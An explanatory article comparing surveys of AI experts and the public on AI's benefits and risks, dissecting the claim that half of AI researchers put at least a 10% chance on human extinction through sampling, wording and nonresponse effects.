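AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, but they also worry about its risks. Most of the experts Pew surveyed worry that the government will regulate AI too little, and a 2026 expert panel thought serious harm from AI was much more likely than members of the public did. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction exaggerates a survey finding. About half of the researchers who answered one version of the question did give at least 10%, but the question also covered outcomes short of extinction.

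### The gap in optimism

Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions between August and October 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
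| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that experts viewed AI more favourably than the public did, but that both groups were more negative than favourable. The 2025 survey covered 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. Among the experts, 33% had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect on society and 51% had a negative one. Among the public, the figures were 10% and 77%.

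One study found that most experts were positive, while the other found more experts negative than positive. The 33% figure comes from only 76 practitioners. Even in a random sample of that size, it would have a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too small to explain the gap between 33% and 56%.

### Who counts as an expert

Pew defined experts as U.S. residents who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS, a leading research conference, and meetings on ethics and policy. They also included business events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, whose speakers may have AI products to sell.

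Pew emailed 7,933 of these people, and about 13% completed the survey. Very few answered the first invitations, so Pew rewrote them to be more appealing and to emphasise the topic, and later offered a $25 gift card. Emphasising the topic could have attracted people with strong opinions. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

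Loakman and Lin recruited people through email lists at a British university, social media and contacts in industry, and asked participants to pass the survey on. They found more members of the public on Reddit and on SurveySwap, a site where people complete each other's surveys. Participants said for themselves whether they were practitioners, and the researchers removed those who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. Most participants lived in Europe.

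Differences in the samples and questions could easily account for the gap between 56% and 33%. Before exclusions, about two-thirds of Loakman and Lin's practitioners were academics, and academics seem to be more sceptical of the industry. Among Pew's experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew asked about the United States over 20 years, while Loakman and Lin asked about society over a period such as 10 years.

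Pew's 17% is the better estimate of the American public's optimism, although Loakman and Lin say Pew's use of a panel creates a substantial bias. Pew recruits its panel by randomly choosing home addresses, while anyone who saw a link could join Loakman and Lin's survey.

The mix of men and women also affects the experts' figures. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall result implies that about 26% of them were women:

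0.74 × 63% + 0.26 × 36% = 56%.

If the survey had included equal numbers of male and female experts, 49.5% of experts would have been positive, still far above the public's 17%. Male experts were also more positive than men in the public (22%), and female experts were more positive than women in the public (12%). Experts are probably more optimistic than the public, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which experts researchers survey.

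### Where experts worry as much or more

The claim that experts are calm fails on several of Pew's other questions.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
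| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

The public was much more worried than the experts about job losses in general and about people losing touch with one another. But the experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers.

Experts also expected more harm than the public did in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) for their forecasts. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters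 and 35% among the public. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.)

Many AI researchers think the public's worries about AI come largely from misunderstanding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

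AI researchers who know more about the risks don't seem to worry less about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI, were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the risks, so neither result proves that learning about them causes worry.

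### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

The claim about extinction comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The research group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so each question received far fewer answers.

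Each extinction question asked what probability respondents put on a named cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version added a time limit.

| Cause named | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
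| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A median of 10% means at least half the answers were 10% or higher, so the claim fits the answers to the question about losing control. AI Impacts lists *The Economist* and several *New York Times* articles, one co-written by Yuval Noah Harari, among the places that cited the 2022 survey. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin criticises Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and the technology critic Tristan Harris for spreading the claim.

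Critics can fairly object that 162 people are not half of all AI researchers, but the small sample is not the main problem. The 162 were randomly selected from the participants, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. The 2023 survey had four times as many answers to the same question and produced the same median, with 51.4% giving at least 10%.

A bigger problem is that the short version of the claim mentions only extinction. Someone who expects humans to survive but permanently lose control of their future could also have answered 10%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some researchers commented that they had other outcomes in mind.

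People who repeat the claim also pick the highest result. Across the three extinction questions in 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. On a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI, "e.g. human extinction", the share was 38%. A fair summary is that between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

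The answers also have a logical flaw. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave higher probabilities in both years. AI Impacts suggested after the 2022 survey that this could be chance, or that a more specific story seems more plausible. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 2023 result. The difference between the means is 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points, and the published standard deviations of 23 and 26 points give a margin of error of

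1.96 × √(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) = 2.3 points.

Naming a cause therefore probably raised the answers, which suggests that many researchers didn't have a settled number in mind.

### How nearly half can say 10% when the median is 5%

For the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2022 the median for the worst outcome was 5%, the mean was 14%, 48% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 25% gave zero. The 100 answers below are invented, but they match all four figures.

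| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 1% | 14 | 39 |
| 5% | 13 | 52 |
| 10% | 20 | 72 |
| 20% | 13 | 85 |
| 50% | 12 | 97 |
| 90% | 3 | 100 |

The 50th and 51st people both said 5%, so the median is 5%. But 48 people said 10% or more. If three of those who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10%, and journalists could have reported in headlines that most researchers saw at least a 10% risk. The mean would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

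The median is unstable here because people choose round numbers, which leaves gaps between answers, while the mean can be pulled up by a few very worried people. In this example, the 15 people who said 50% or 90% account for 8.7 of the mean's 14.1 percentage points.

The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" also matters. In the table, 48 people gave at least 10%, but only 28 gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same 2023 results, although their chart is labelled "10% or higher".

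### Forecasts that move by decades

Wording had much larger effects in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later, although the two events sound almost identical because occupations are made up of tasks.

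The researchers can't fully explain why people answered the questions about occupations and tasks differently. People asked about occupations first had to consider four examples, including surgeons and truck drivers, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although the question asked only what would be possible. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

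Researchers' forecasts also depended on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

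These effects concern dates, but estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive. In another study, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

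AI Impacts replies that a researcher who really meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that 5% was a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, but a weaker one to the idea that people would have formed a different opinion if they had seen the lightning example. AI Impacts adds that nobody appears to have repeated that experiment, and that the lower estimates might not be more accurate.

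### The researchers who didn't answer

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part. If those most worried about AI were keener to answer, the results would exaggerate concern. Suppose that researchers who would give at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to respond as the rest. If *t* is their true share, the survey would show

measured share = 2t ÷ (1 + t).

A measured share of 51.4% would then mean a true share of about 35%.

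AI Impacts took several steps to avoid over-representing people interested in AI risk. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid participants $50, which gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to answer. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

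That last check is the strongest, because people who have hardly thought about the issue are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote it. But it can't rule out the opposite problem, that researchers who find such questions silly stay away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective.

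AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have given a risk below 10%, including them would lower the share who gave at least 10% from 51.4% to about 44% (0.85 × 51.4). This calculation leaves out the larger number who never opened the survey. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied. Two of them mentioned objections to the effects of such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems.

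Other critics question who was invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, two of which Pew included. Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do more work, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer.

AI Impacts found that women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and that they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of risk than others, so their lower response rate would have made the results look less alarming.

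Some critics suspect bias because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, which also fund campaigns about existential risk. This funding is a reason to look closely at the questions, as with the Future of Life Institute's poll on pausing AI, but it doesn't show bias. The checks make it hard to dismiss the 5% median as the work of a few activists. They give less support to the claim about half of researchers, since even a moderate bias could mean the true share is well below 50%.

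### What newer surveys and panels show

In 2025, researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports how often different worries came up in 3,718 answers.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
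| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Keeping AI aligned with human values or under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Karanam reasonably concludes that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. But the article's title suggests that they aren't concerned about it at all, which the survey question can't show. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about criminals using AI today, and would then be counted under malicious use. Karanam also notes that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 4% for what appears to be the same survey, well below the 15% for its own survey.

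The 2026 forecasting panel asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked this for a scenario in which AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant, and for one in which AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the experts' median forecasts.

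| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's figures aren't directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. A catastrophe could meet the panel's definition without coming close to extinction, and a bloodless takeover by AI would not count. Still, the panel's estimates of 2% to 10% by 2100 are close to the 5% and 10% medians from the earlier surveys, even though its organisers recruited different experts and asked a different question. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were only a product of AI Impacts' methods.

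Medians also hide very large disagreements. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute selected 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because participants were selected this way, the project can't show how common either view is.

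Prominent individuals are an even poorer guide to typical expert opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. These estimates deserve attention because of who made them, but journalists are more likely to report a famous scientist's alarming number than an unknown researcher's estimate of 1%.

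*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a self-selected audience can differ from experts. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in that survey. The event's wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since 2023, but the paper also names self-selection as a likely reason for the gap.

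### Optimists who still see a risk of catastrophe

Being positive about AI and thinking a catastrophe very unlikely are different opinions, and many researchers hold only the first. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. As a share of everyone who answered, that is

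0.683 × 0.484 = 33%.

In the AI Impacts survey, 57.8% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to a catastrophe, and more than half of those researchers were optimists overall. These results don't conflict with Pew's finding that 56% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States.

Someone can also expect AI to eliminate jobs and spread lies but think extinction is far-fetched. These invented forecasts show how an optimistic expert could see a greater risk of catastrophe than a pessimistic member of the public.

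| Long-term outcome | Expert | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% | 5% |
| On balance good | 45% | 15% |
| Neutral | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 59% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 1% |

An expert might think a good outcome from AI is 70% likely, while a member of the public thinks a bad one is 60% likely. In a poll about AI's overall effect, the expert would look calm and the member of the public would look afraid. Yet the expert could still think extinction or something similar is five times as likely as the member of the public does.

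Strong expectations of extinction from AI may be more common among American voters than among AI researchers. In the 2026 poll by *The Argument*, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about one researcher in ten gave an outcome that bad at least a 25% chance. The comparison is rough because the surveys took place almost three years apart and "likely" doesn't correspond to a specific probability.
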